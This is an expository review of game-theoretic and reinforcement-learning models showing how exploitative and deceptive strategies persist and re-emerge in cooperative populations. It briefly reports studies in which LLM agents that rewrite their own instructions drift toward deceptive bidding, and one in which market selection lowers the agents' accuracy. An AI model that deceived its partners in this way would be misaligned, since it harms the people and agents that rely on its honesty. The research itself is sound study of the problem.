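# How deceptive and exploitative strategies persist and return in populations of learning agents

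## Games, strategies and populations that learn

Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning both study populations whose members meet, earn payoffs and change their behaviour in response. Researchers in both fields repeatedly find that agents who exploit or deceive their partners persist in small numbers, or return after cooperation has spread. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) shows this pattern in a simulated society of 20 agents. In every round, each agent saw the last move of all the others and picked a partner, and the two then either cooperated or defected. At first nearly all of them learned to defect. Then they got better at picking partners who had recently cooperated, and for a while they defected against those partners. By episode 7,500 mutual cooperation was rising steadily,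 but agent 16, which always defected, was one of the two highest earners. The other, agent 7, always cooperated. Defectors as a group were then earning less than cooperators, because more and more agents had learned to retaliate. But a defector earned 4 points from a cooperator and only 1 from another defector, so each agent that began to cooperate gave agent 16 another partner to exploit.

### Three social dilemmas

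The agents in that simulation played the prisoner's dilemma, the best known social dilemma. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. Defecting earned an agent 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defected. Defecting therefore earned more either way, but two defectors got only 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

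The donation game reduces the dilemma to two numbers. Each player may give up a payoff of c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The table shows the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 beside the prisoner's dilemma of Anastassacos and colleagues.

| Own move and partner's move | Own payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | b − c = 2 |
| Cooperate, partner defects | 0 | −c = −1 |
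| Defect, partner cooperates | 4 | b = 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

The two columns differ by exactly 1 in every row, so strategically they are the same game. If a share x of a population cooperates and partners meet at random for a single round, a defector in the donation game averages 3x and a cooperator 3x − 1. As cooperation spreads, a defector's average payoff rises from almost 0 to almost 3, but its lead over cooperators, and so the incentive to defect, stays at 1 point. That incentive can vary only if partners have some way to respond to a defection.

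The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players can contribute to a pool, the pool grows by a factor of r, and all n players share it equally whether or not they contributed. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives player i's payoff as (r/n)Σaⱼ − aᵢ, where aᵢ is the player's own contribution and the sum runs over all players' contributions. Suppose four players can each contribute 1, and r = 2. If all contribute, each nets 1. If one holds back, the pool grows to 6 and each share is 1.5, so the free rider nets 1.5 and the contributors net 0.5 each. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. The dilemma exists whenever r is more than 1, so that the group gains from a contribution, but less than n, so that the contributor loses by it.

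### Always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a strategy can respond to the partner's earlier moves. Three simple strategies appear throughout the literature: ALLC always cooperates, ALLD always defects, and TFT (tit-for-tat) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. TFT is a conditional cooperator, meaning an agent that cooperates only with partners it takes to be cooperative.

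Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, write such strategies as two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. ALLC is then (1, 1), ALLD is (0, 0) and TFT is (1, 0). The difference p − q measures how much a player's behavior depends on the partner's. Wolfe and Plotkin show that in a long repeated donation game, each additional act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by b times the partner's p − q. Cooperating more therefore increases the player's payoff only if the partner's p − q exceeds c/b, which is one third in the example above. Since p − q is 1 for TFT but 0 for ALLC, the best reply to a player who always cooperates is to defect.

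Suppose each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. If both players use TFT or ALLC, in any combination, each averages 20 points. ALLD averages 30 points against ALLC but gets only 3 against TFT, all in the opening round.

A rare strategy invades a population when it earns more than the common ones and so spreads. By the totals above, a lone ALLD player invades a population of ALLC (30 against 20) but not one of TFT (3 against 20). An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. The formal test also rules out some ties. The common strategy must earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it or, if those two payoffs are equal, more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* notes that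 defection is the only strategy that passes in the one-round prisoner's dilemma with random meetings. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) reports that no strategy passes in the repeated game. TFT fails because ALLC ties with it on both counts, with each player earning 20 points in every pairing, so ALLC can spread among TFT players by luck (neutral drift) and leave an opening for ALLD.

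In a finite population, even a mutant strategy that selection favours usually dies out by chance. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a probability of 0.013 that a single TFT mutant takes over a population of 100 ALLD players, in a game where TFT's loss in the opening round does not count. The probability for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would be 0.01.

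### Four ways in which strategies change

The studies use four processes to turn payoffs into changes of strategy: copying, mutation with selection, reinforcement learning, and self-revision by language models.

The replicator equation is the standard description of copying in a very large population, and it describes breeding equally well. Under this equation, a strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to its current share times the difference between its payoff and the population average. If half of a population cooperates in the one-round donation game above, cooperators average 0.5 and defectors 1.5. The overall average is 1, so the cooperators' share shrinks and the defectors' share grows. A strategy whose share is zero stays at zero because growth is proportional to current share.

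Simulations of finite populations often have a randomly chosen agent compare itself with another and copy it with a probability that depends on the difference in payoff. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), where the "strategies" are whole language models, that probability is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the other agent's lead in points. The chance of copying is 73 per cent when the other agent is one point ahead, 50 per cent when the two are tied and 27 per cent when the other is one point behind, so luck always affects which strategies spread. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) also uses imitation. Language models write strategies as computer code under a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, and simulated users copy the combinations of model and attitude that earn more.

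Mutation introduces strategies that nobody currently plays, which copying alone cannot do. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes the most popular model of this kind, the Moran process. At each step one individual, more likely a successful one, produces an offspring that replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The offspring is usually an exact copy, but with a small probability μ it has a random strategy. No individual learns anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models. Its 20 agents solved arithmetic problems using the same underlying model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one with a mutated copy of a profitable agent's instructions. In a market that charged agents for every token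 (roughly, a fragment of a word) they wrote, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent over 25 rounds, though the agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback. Accuracy did not fall in a control without selection.

A reinforcement learner changes its behaviour in response to its own rewards. The usual method in small games is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of what each move is worth in each situation. It normally picks the move with the highest estimate but occasionally picks at random to explore. After each round, it shifts the estimate for the move it made part of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and a discounted value for the best move available next. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on the future, an agent that values cooperation at 2 and gets 0 for it lowers the estimate to 1.8. The agent does not need to know what anyone else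 earns. Zheng and colleagues count this in favour of such models as accounts of human behaviour, since people often see what others do but not what they get for it. But they also cite experiments that attribute about 62 per cent of people's strategic choices to imitation.

Self-revision is unique to language models. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts. After a session, the agent reviews its own moves, its opponent's moves and the rewards, draws a lesson, and rewrites its own instructions, while the underlying model stays the same. A single rewrite can change an agent's behaviour considerably, whereas a Q-learner would need many rounds. Ying and colleagues report a drift towards deceptive bids and call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their agents revised their instructions only once. One revision cannot show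 whether a rare honest bidder would do better or worse once deception was common.

The same game can end differently depending on which process a study uses. Wolfe and Plotkin cite earlier work on (p, q) strategies in which imitation with mutation makes a population alternate endlessly between cooperative and uncooperative phases. Each of their own 2,500 simulated agents instead adjusts p and q slightly in whichever direction most improves its payoff. When all agents learn at the same rate, the population ends at ALLD. When learning rates vary from agent to agent, it settles near "generous" TFT, which answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives some defections.

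### Exploitation and deception

Exploitation means gaining a higher payoff at the expense of a partner who cooperates. Deception means leading another agent to a false belief, to the deceiver's advantage. Either can occur without the other. Agent 16 exploited its partners openly, since everybody could see its last move and an agent that it picked could not refuse to play. A poker player who bluffs deceives an opponent about the strength of a hand, but does not exploit a cooperator because the opponent is also playing to win. An agent does both when it promises to cooperate, gains a cooperative partner through that promise, and then defects.

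Not everyone uses the words this way. Anastassacos and colleagues call it "deception" when an agent cooperates and its partner defects, even if neither misled the other. Ying and colleagues count behaviour as deception only if it *intentionally* misleads. That condition may suit language models, whose output can include reasons for their actions, but it would leave out evolved robots and simple learners, where a misleading signal becomes common merely because it earns higher payoffs. Moves and payoffs are enough to establish exploitation, while establishing deception requires comparing what an agent conveyed with what was true.

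### Four meanings of persistence and re-emergence

A strategy persists if it stays in the population, or in one agent's conduct, despite pressure against it. It re-emerges if it returns after becoming rare or vanishing. Agent 16's success at episode 7,500 shows a defector surviving at a single point in time, which several quite different processes could explain.

Defectors can form a stable minority, at a share where they earn exactly as much as everybody else. This requires the advantage of exploiting others to shrink as exploiters multiply. In the one-round donation game, defectors lead by c at every share, so they take over. The advantage does shrink in the hawk–dove game, where two animals contest a resource worth 2. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two doves get 1 each. Two hawks fight, the loser suffers an injury worth 10, and each hawk averages −4. When one animal in ten is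 a hawk, hawks average 1.4 and doves 0.9. When three in ten are hawks, hawks average 0.2 and doves 0.7. The population settles at one hawk in five and returns there after a disturbance.

A recurring cycle has no such resting point. García and van Veelen find cycles in the early simulations of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, where cooperation collapsed into defection and reciprocating strategies then displaced the defectors. Individual learners can cycle too. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes two Q-learners in a two-player version of the public goods game. Occasionally the estimated value of cooperating drops below that of defecting, and the agents switch to defection. The estimated value of defecting then falls almost at once, and they switch back. These learners have no memory of past play, so neither is retaliating. Some cycles eventually end.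 In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024), one learner repeatedly exploits another, which punishes it and then resumes cooperation. Each round of punishment leaves the exploited learner less inclined to resume cooperating, until cooperation collapses. A cycle and a stable minority can have the same average share of defectors over a long run, so telling them apart requires a record over time.

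Some defection comes only from mutation or exploration. The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues made a random move 5 per cent of the time when playing the dilemma, and half of all random moves are defections, so 2.5 per cent of moves would have been defections even if every agent had learned to cooperate unconditionally. *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* shows cooperation approaching 50 per cent under every social norm as the exploration rate approaches 1, because agents then do little except try out strategies. Defection that comes only from exploration disappears when the experimenter switches exploration off. Exploration can also do lasting damage, because the other agents learn from the random moves. Anastassacos and colleagues got less cooperation overall when they raised the exploration rate. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation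 in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where all agents share one policy, cooperation declines steadily as exploration increases, and it drops fastest where the payoffs favour defection most.

Finally, each new learner may discover exploitation on its own. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports experiments in which a selfish newcomer learned a coin-collecting game from scratch alongside a player with a fixed policy. Newcomers who faced an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. They had no defector to copy or inherit from, so removing every defector from such a population beforehand would not have prevented this. The established player's response did make a difference, since newcomers who faced a partner modelled on tit-for-tat learned to cooperate.

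## Mathematical models of defectors returning to cooperative populations

A newcomer does best by defecting if it meets only unconditional cooperators, but by cooperating if it meets tit-for-tat players. Cooperative populations often contain both types, in proportions that change over time. Mathematical models identify the share of unconditional cooperators above which defection does better than cooperation, and they show how a population can drift past that threshold without any change in players' scores.

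### What rises as cooperation spreads

In the one-round donation game, a cooperator gives up c to give its partner b. A defector's average payoff, bx, rises with the share x of cooperators, but a defector always earns c more than a cooperator. In other prisoner's dilemmas, this lead can change with x. Suppose a defector earns T against a cooperator, a cooperator earns S against a defector, and each player earns R for mutual cooperation or P for mutual defection. The defector's lead is then T − R if the partner cooperates and P − S if the partner defects. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the lead rises from 1 among defectors to 2 among cooperators. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* examines repeated games among strategies that tend to do what their partners did. Selection and mutation can stabilise cooperation among these strategies if T − R is smaller than P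 − S and matches last long enough. If T − R is equal or larger, the population oscillates between cooperation and defection. This includes the donation game, where both differences equal c.

The level of cooperation also matters when exploitation has a fixed cost. Suppose some agents can recognise open defectors and cooperate only with cooperators, so that they average (b − c)x. A defector that disguises itself as a cooperator at a fixed cost k averages bx − k, so it does better than these agents only when x exceeds k/c. With c = 1 and k = 0.4, the disguised defector does better once more than 40 per cent of the population cooperates, because it then exploits enough cooperators to make up for the cost of the disguise.

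In a repeated game, players who always cooperate (ALLC) and players who use tit-for-tat (TFT) may cooperate equally often, but only TFT players retaliate against defection. If ALLC players replace TFT players, a population can therefore become much easier to exploit while its level of cooperation stays at 100 per cent.

### One turn of the cycle

The simplest model of this process has three strategies: ALLD, TFT and ALLC. The table gives each player's total payoff in the donation game for b = 2, c = 1 and matches of n = 10 rounds.

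| Own strategy | Against ALLC | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| TFT | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| ALLD | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose everybody starts with ALLD. A lone TFT player loses 1 point in each match because it cooperates in the first round, while defectors get 0 from each other. But two TFT players who meet get 10 each, so TFT does better than average once enough players use it. By the table, TFT's payoff minus the population average is d(9t − 1), where d is the share of ALLD and t the share of TFT. As long as any defectors are present, TFT therefore spreads if its share is above one ninth and shrinks if its share is below that, whatever the proportions of the other two strategies. The general threshold is c/[(n − 1)(b − c)], so longer matches make it easier for TFT to displace ALLD. In a population of 100, a TFT mutant has to multiply to 12 players by chance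 before selection favours it.

Once the defectors are gone, TFT and ALLC earn equal payoffs, so their shares change only by neutral drift. A single ALLC mutant among 100 players has a 1 in 45 chance of growing to 45 copies before it dies out, because the expected number of copies stays at one. In a population of 1,000, each mutant's chance of reaching the same share is about ten times smaller, but ten times as many mutants arise, so a larger population alone gives little protection against this drift.

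ALLC often also has an advantage over TFT. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* points out that when one of two TFT players defects by mistake, a long run of retaliation can follow that lowers their payoffs, which ALLC players avoid. TFT may also take more effort to play, because it has to keep track of the partner's moves.

The growth of ALLC eventually makes defection profitable. A rare ALLD player gets nb from each ALLC player and b, all of it in the opening round, from each TFT player. If ALLC makes up a share y of the cooperators, ALLD averages ynb + (1 − y)b, while the cooperators earn n(b − c). ALLD therefore invades when

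y > [n(b − c) − b] / [b(n − 1)].

For b = 2, c = 1 and n = 10, this threshold is 8/18, or 4/9. A defector averages 9.2 points at an ALLC share of 40 per cent, less than the cooperators' 10, but at 50 per cent it averages 11 and spreads. In very long matches the threshold approaches 1 − c/b, which is one half in this example. The threshold is much lower when cooperation creates little surplus. With b = 1.2 and the same c and n, defectors can spread once the ALLC share exceeds about 7.4 per cent.

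The same threshold applies if every player becomes more forgiving. "Generous" TFT forgives a defection with probability q, so a defector gets the benefit in a fraction q of the later rounds. A mixed population with a share q of ALLC gives it the same amount on average. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) show that a generous TFT population can sustain full cooperation only if q is at most 1 − c/(bδ), where δ is the probability that two players meet again. With δ = 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average, the limit is again 4/9. Defectors can therefore return even if nobody plays ALLC, if the reciprocators become lenient enough.

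Once ALLD has invaded, the outcome depends on how much TFT is left. An ALLC player loses 10 points in each match with a defector and a TFT player loses only 1, so ALLC declines much faster than TFT as ALLD spreads. The replicator equation gives three possible outcomes for a very large population without mutation.

| ALLC share when the first defectors arrive | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 4/9 | ALLD dies out at once |
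| Between 4/9 and 8/9 | ALLD spreads, depletes ALLC and then dies out, leaving more TFT than before |
| Above 8/9 | ALLD takes over |

In a population that starts with 80 per cent ALLC and 20 per cent TFT, for example, a handful of defectors grow to about 65 per cent. They then run out of ALLC players to exploit and die out, and TFT ends up with more than 99 per cent. If ALLC starts at 90 per cent, TFT is already below one ninth, so it shrinks along with ALLC until everybody defects. Defectors therefore restore the population's defences only if they invade early enough. Otherwise cooperation collapses and TFT has to start again from a few mutants.

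### Populations that keep cycling

ALLC, ALLD and TFT do not cycle indefinitely under the replicator equation alone. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed infinitely long matches with Axelrod's payoffs, where TFT's loss in the opening round does not affect its average payoff. If TFT carries no payoff penalty for its complexity, almost every population ends up as a mixture of TFT and ALLC with no defectors. But if there is even a tiny penalty (a "complexity cost"), ALLC displaces TFT whenever defectors are scarce, and ALLD eventually takes over permanently.

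Mutation can prevent that ending by creating a limit cycle, a loop to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Toupo and colleagues examined all six one-way mutations, in which one strategy occasionally turns into another, and mutation in all directions at once. Limit cycles appeared in every case, with the population always moving from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. They exist even for arbitrarily small mutation probabilities and complexity costs, if the two are in a suitable proportion. In one example, where 8 per cent of the offspring of ALLD players became ALLC players and TFT's complexity cost was 0.04 points per round, ALLD was nearly absent except during brief spikes.

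Toupo and colleagues see these cycles as good for cooperation, since without mutation their model ends in ALLD. But in both cases of one-way mutation that they present in detail, the cycle coexists with a stable state at or near ALLD, and a population that starts close to that state stays there. When mutation goes in all directions, almost every population ends up on the cycle for some parameter values. For others, the cycle shrinks to a point where the three strategies keep constant shares and defectors are a stable minority.

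Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, had earlier studied the three strategies in finite populations, where chance affects which strategies spread. TFT again had a complexity cost, and each strategy mutated into the other two with equal probability. They observed the full cycle even though ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. According to Toupo and colleagues, the populations nevertheless spent nearly all their time close to all-TFT.

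Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, found that cooperation can rise and fall chaotically, with no apparent pattern, in a mixed population of simple strategies that each respond only to the previous round. A long cooperative period in such a population is therefore not evidence that defection has permanently disappeared.

### Indirect invasion

García and van Veelen argue that no strategy can stop the cycle, even one cleverer than TFT. They call the route from TFT through ALLC to ALLD an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by drift and allows a strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself. Their earlier theoretical work showed that such a route leads out of every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma (where no player can gain by switching strategy alone), provided matches last long enough. These routes exist because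 most of the situations that strategies could respond to never arise in a given population. When everybody cooperates, players who would retaliate against defection earn exactly as much as players who would not, so the willingness to retaliate can disappear through drift.

Populations can leave defection in the same way. "Suspicious" TFT defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so against ALLD it always defects and earns the same payoff. If it becomes common by drift, it can be invaded by a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. The suspicious players copy the mutant's first move, so both players cooperate from the second round on. This route does not require a chance cluster of TFT players, because selection favours the final mutant once there are enough suspicious players.

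García and van Veelen simulated populations of up to about 1,000 agents whose strategies were finite automata, machines that switch between internal states in response to the partner's moves. The number of states was unlimited. Each mutation added or deleted a state, changed the move made in a state, or redirected a transition. The populations started with ALLD (always defect), the mutation probability was 1 in 10,000, and each match had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round. With their payoffs, ALLD could invade a mixture of TFT (tit-for-tat) and ALLC (always cooperate) once ALLC made up more than 5/9 of the mixture.

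García and van Veelen tracked how populations moved from one strategy to another by recording which strategies made up at least 90 per cent of the population and whether each newcomer was neutral, advantageous or disadvantageous. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. Disadvantageous strategies are less likely to spread by luck in larger populations, but selection does not act against neutral strategies.

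van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, had also allowed an unlimited range of strategies, and García and van Veelen list that work among the models that produce cycles. They conclude that more intelligent strategies would not remove the instability, because their theoretical result covers every deterministic strategy. The result establishes that a way out of cooperation always exists. How soon a population takes it, and how quickly cooperation then recovers, depends on how new strategies arise.

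### Models in which cooperation lasts

In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) evolved automata whose transitions were partly random. Twenty agents all played one another in each of 1,000 iterations, with 30 runs for each method of selection. Cooperation emerged consistently when only the highest scorers survived, and average scores came close to the 3 points for mutual cooperation. It failed to dominate when survivors were chosen at random, even if high scorers had more offspring. The successful populations used trigger strategies, which cooperate until the partner defects and then punish. The best known of these, "grim", never cooperates with that partner again.

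Kuan and Salecha report that these populations reached evolutionarily stable states and resisted mutation, but their runs show only that cooperation lasted for the length of the simulation. When nobody defects, Grim earns the same payoff as always-cooperate (ALLC), just as tit-for-tat (TFT) does, so ALLC can still spread by drift. García and van Veelen stress that simulations must run long enough to reveal cycles, and cite one that ran for up to 90,000 generations.

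Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that higher mutation rates can hold the drift back. In their main simulations, populations of 100 or 200 played the repeated donation game with strategies of the (p, q) type. At each step, a player either picked a random strategy, with probability u, or considered copying another player. With b = 2c and u = 0.0001, the most common strategies were ALLD and others that always defected after a defection and seldom cooperated after cooperation. At u = 0.01, generous TFT predominated. Mutation rates around 0.01 produced high cooperation even when b was less than 2c, while very rare mutation produced hardly any under the same conditions.

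To explain the effect, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to ALLD, ALLC and a generous TFT that forgives one defection in ten. With 100 players and c = 0.7b, mutation rates between about 2.5 and 6 per cent gave a cooperation rate of around 90 per cent. At rates of 0.4 per cent or less, nearly everyone played ALLD nearly all the time. When they removed ALLC, the peak in cooperation at intermediate rates disappeared. The benefit of mutation therefore depends on how it affects the drift towards ALLC.

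Frequent mutation keeps a few defectors in the population, which breaks the tie between reciprocators and unconditional cooperators. In the ten-round example above, TFT earns 9d more than ALLC, where d is the share of ALLD. If defectors make up 1 per cent of the population, TFT's advantage is 0.09 points per match, which is small but lasts as long as the defectors remain. A small, persistent share of defectors therefore helps prevent defectors from becoming common again. Mutation also helps populations in which cooperation has already collapsed, by supplying reciprocators until enough are present at once to profit from each other.

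Pal and colleagues found that exploration had a similar benefit when players could choose what to base their cooperation on. Under direct reciprocity, a player responds to how its current partner has treated it. Under indirect reciprocity, it responds to how that partner has treated others. Under generalized reciprocity, it responds to how anyone has treated it, so a player who meets a defector may defect against the next, innocent partner. When players mainly imitated each other, generalized reciprocity often led the population into defection, even in conditions that favoured cooperation, but when they explored new strategies more often, direct reciprocity produced stable cooperation.

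In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents whose strategies depended on the outcomes of the last one or two rounds. With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 agents and a rate of 0.01, populations reached the maximum average payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas Nowak tested. In larger populations, cooperation remained high in the donation game even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

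Defectors can still return after a population reaches the maximum. In the donation game with c at 95 per cent of b, Nowak's populations moved between cooperative and defective states, and mutation changed how long they stayed in each. In a population of 1,000, a typical defective spell lasted around 80,000 generations at the lowest mutation rates, but only a few hundred at a rate near 0.005. Cooperative spells were longest at a rate near 0.0003, where they lasted around 50,000 generations, about 2.5 times as long as when mutation was very rare. Cooperation remained open to invasion, as García and van Veelen's theory requires, but defective spells had become so short that they hardly affected the average.

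### The assumptions that decide the outcome

The models differ most clearly in how often new strategies appear. In García and van Veelen's populations of about 1,000, one mutant appeared roughly every ten generations, while in Nowak's populations of the same size, with a mutation rate of 0.01, ten appeared in every generation. When mutants are rare, a population can drift a long way towards ALLC before a defector appears and exploits it. Comparing these two models does not isolate the effect of the mutation rate, because they also differ in their strategies and in how selection works. However, Tkadlec and colleagues and Nowak both varied the mutation rate within a single model and found the same effect. Too much mutation also destroys cooperation, because random choice of strategies then overwhelms selection.

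When mutation is rare, either cooperation or defection can be the usual state. Imhof and colleagues found populations that spent most of their time near TFT, while Tkadlec and colleagues proved that a large population with ALLD, generous TFT and ALLC spends almost all its time at ALLD when mutation is rare enough. The cycle runs in the same order in both models, so the usual state depends on how long each stage lasts, which varies with the payoffs, the exact form of reciprocity and the process of selection.

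Population size changes the effect of mutation. In Nowak's populations of 100, more mutation only shortened the cooperative spells, whereas in populations of 1,000 a moderate amount lengthened them. Cooperation usually ended because reciprocators had drifted into being too lenient, and Nowak attributes the difference to the diverse strategies that a large population can hold, which slow this drift. With c at about 95 per cent of b and strategies that remember two rounds, the median payoff rose from 54 per cent of the maximum in populations of 100 to 97 per cent in populations of 1,000.

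Nowak's result also depends on which mutants appear. He made mutation favour probabilities of cooperation close to 0 or 1, so strategies such as TFT arose often. When he drew all probabilities uniformly from the whole range, many games failed to reach the maximum. He cites two earlier studies in which mutants that resembled their parents produced less cooperation than mutants drawn from the whole range of strategies. García and van Veelen's automata change one small step at a time, so their mutants are the kind that reduced cooperation in those studies. A learner that adjusts its behaviour gradually resembles those automata more than it resembles Nowak's agents, which can switch to any strategy at once.

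Very strong selection can hinder cooperation, as can very weak selection. A population of defectors can often return to cooperation only if a few reciprocators multiply while they still earn less than the defectors. In the example above, TFT earns less when it makes up less than one ninth of the population. Reciprocators hardly ever multiply this way if agents almost never copy anyone who earns less. With extremely strong selection, Nowak's populations of 100 spent at most about 15 per cent of their time in the cooperative state, even at the best mutation rate.

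The outcome also depends on how much cooperation is worth. As c approaches b, the surplus b − c from mutual cooperation shrinks towards zero, but a defector's lead over a cooperator stays at c. Stronger selection magnifies both equally, so it cannot change their ratio. In Nowak's simulations with c at 99 per cent of b, cooperation failed entirely in populations below about 2,500. At 99.8 per cent, it collapsed even in populations of 10,000.

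## Mathematical models of deceivers who pass as cooperators

Reciprocators can retaliate only against defections they notice. In the models described so far, they noticed all or nearly all defections, so defectors could return only after reciprocators had become too lenient or had given way to unconditional cooperators. A defector that hides its defections can exploit strict reciprocators too. But hiding usually lowers a defector's payoff, a loss that open defectors avoid. Deceivers therefore compete with open defectors as well as with cooperators, and the outcome depends largely on which of these two rivals is stronger.

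### Cooperators, open defectors and deceivers

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a very large population whose members meet at random and play a repeated donation game. Each member is a conditional cooperator, an open defector or a deceiver. Open defectors, whom McNally and Jackson call "honest", always defect and do not hide it. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with open defectors in a proportion s of encounters, because the cooperators make mistakes or do not yet know their partner. Deceivers also always defect, but they give up d of their payoff per round to hide it, for instance by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about their past.

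A conditional cooperator fails to recognise a deceiver with probability q and then cooperates. If it does recognise the deceiver, it treats it like an open defector and still cooperates in a proportion s of cases. A deceiver therefore receives cooperation with probability q + (1 − q)s, or q + s − qs. If x, y and z are the shares of conditional cooperators, deceivers and open defectors, the average payoffs are:

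| Type | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | (b − c)x − c(q + s − qs)y − csz |
| Deceiver | b(q + s − qs)x − d |
| Open defector | bsx |

If b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and nearly everybody is a conditional cooperator, cooperators earn 1 per round and a lone open defector earns 0.3. If q = 0.8, a deceiver receives cooperation in 84 per cent of its encounters and earns 1.26 − d, so deceivers invade if d is below 0.26. If q = 0.5, it receives cooperation in 60 per cent of its encounters and earns 0.9 − d. This is less than 1 even when d, the payoff lost to hiding, is zero, so rare deceivers cannot invade. With d = 0.15, they invade if they escape recognition more than about 71 per cent of the time.

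When d stays at 0.15 and deceivers with q = 0.8 invade, their payoff advantage over cooperators grows from 0.11 when deceivers are rare to 0.27 when cooperators are rare, so they displace the cooperators. But deceivers gain only from cooperators. Once cooperators make up less than about 16 per cent of the population, the extra cooperation a deceiver obtains adds less to its payoff than hiding subtracts, and open defectors do better. When the cooperators are gone, a deceiver's payoff is −0.15 and an open defector's is 0, so open defectors take over.

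Cooperators cannot recover once they are rare, because a lone conditional cooperator cooperates with one in five open defectors and earns an average payoff of −0.1. By the payoffs above, cooperators do better than open defectors only if they make up more than one eighth of the population. Deceivers therefore allow open defectors to invade a population that they could not have invaded alone. ALLC players have the same effect in the cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC, but ALLC players become common by drift, whereas selection favours deceivers from the start.

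### A lasting minority of deceivers

With a constant q, McNally and Jackson found no stable mixture of types, so deceivers appear only temporarily. They then assumed that cooperators learn to recognise deception as it becomes more common, and used the simplest such rule, q = 1 − y. Under this rule, a cooperator's chance of recognising a deceiver rises from almost zero when deceivers are very rare to almost one when they are very common.

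A lone deceiver among cooperators now earns b − d, while the cooperators earn b − c, so it invades whenever hiding costs less than cooperating. A lone cooperator among deceivers can also invade. It loses cs, or 0.1, while the deceivers lose 0.15 each because they bear the cost of hiding even when there are almost no cooperators to hide from. The two types earn the same when 0.8x² − 0.4x − 0.05 = 0, which gives x = 0.604. The population settles at about 60 per cent cooperators and 40 per cent deceivers, and each type earns about 0.47 per round, compared with 1 in a population without deceivers. Of the 0.53 difference, 0.47 comes from lost cooperation and 0.06 from the cost of hiding. An open defector would earn only 0.18 in this population, so it cannot invade.

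The cost of hiding determines how many deceivers the population can hold. The following values come from the same equations, again with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2.

| Cost of hiding, d | Deceivers | Payoff of both types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9% | 0.87 |
| 0.30 | 19% | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 40% | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Below 0.05 | No stable mixture | 0, since open defectors take over |

The less payoff deceivers lose by hiding, the more common they become, until that loss, d, falls below 0.05. Deceivers then earn more than cooperators whatever each type's share of the population, so they eliminate the cooperators and lose to open defectors as before. In this model, deceivers can survive only if hiding lowers their payoff enough that some cooperators remain for them to exploit.

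How far the result applies to other populations depends on the assumption about detection. The rule makes a very rare deceiver practically unrecognisable, so deceivers can always invade when d is less than c. Cooperators who were already good at spotting the first few deceivers would keep them out, as in the example with q fixed at 0.5. The mixture is also only one possible end state. A population that starts with only open defectors stays that way, because a lone cooperator or deceiver earns less than they do.

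### The test on primates

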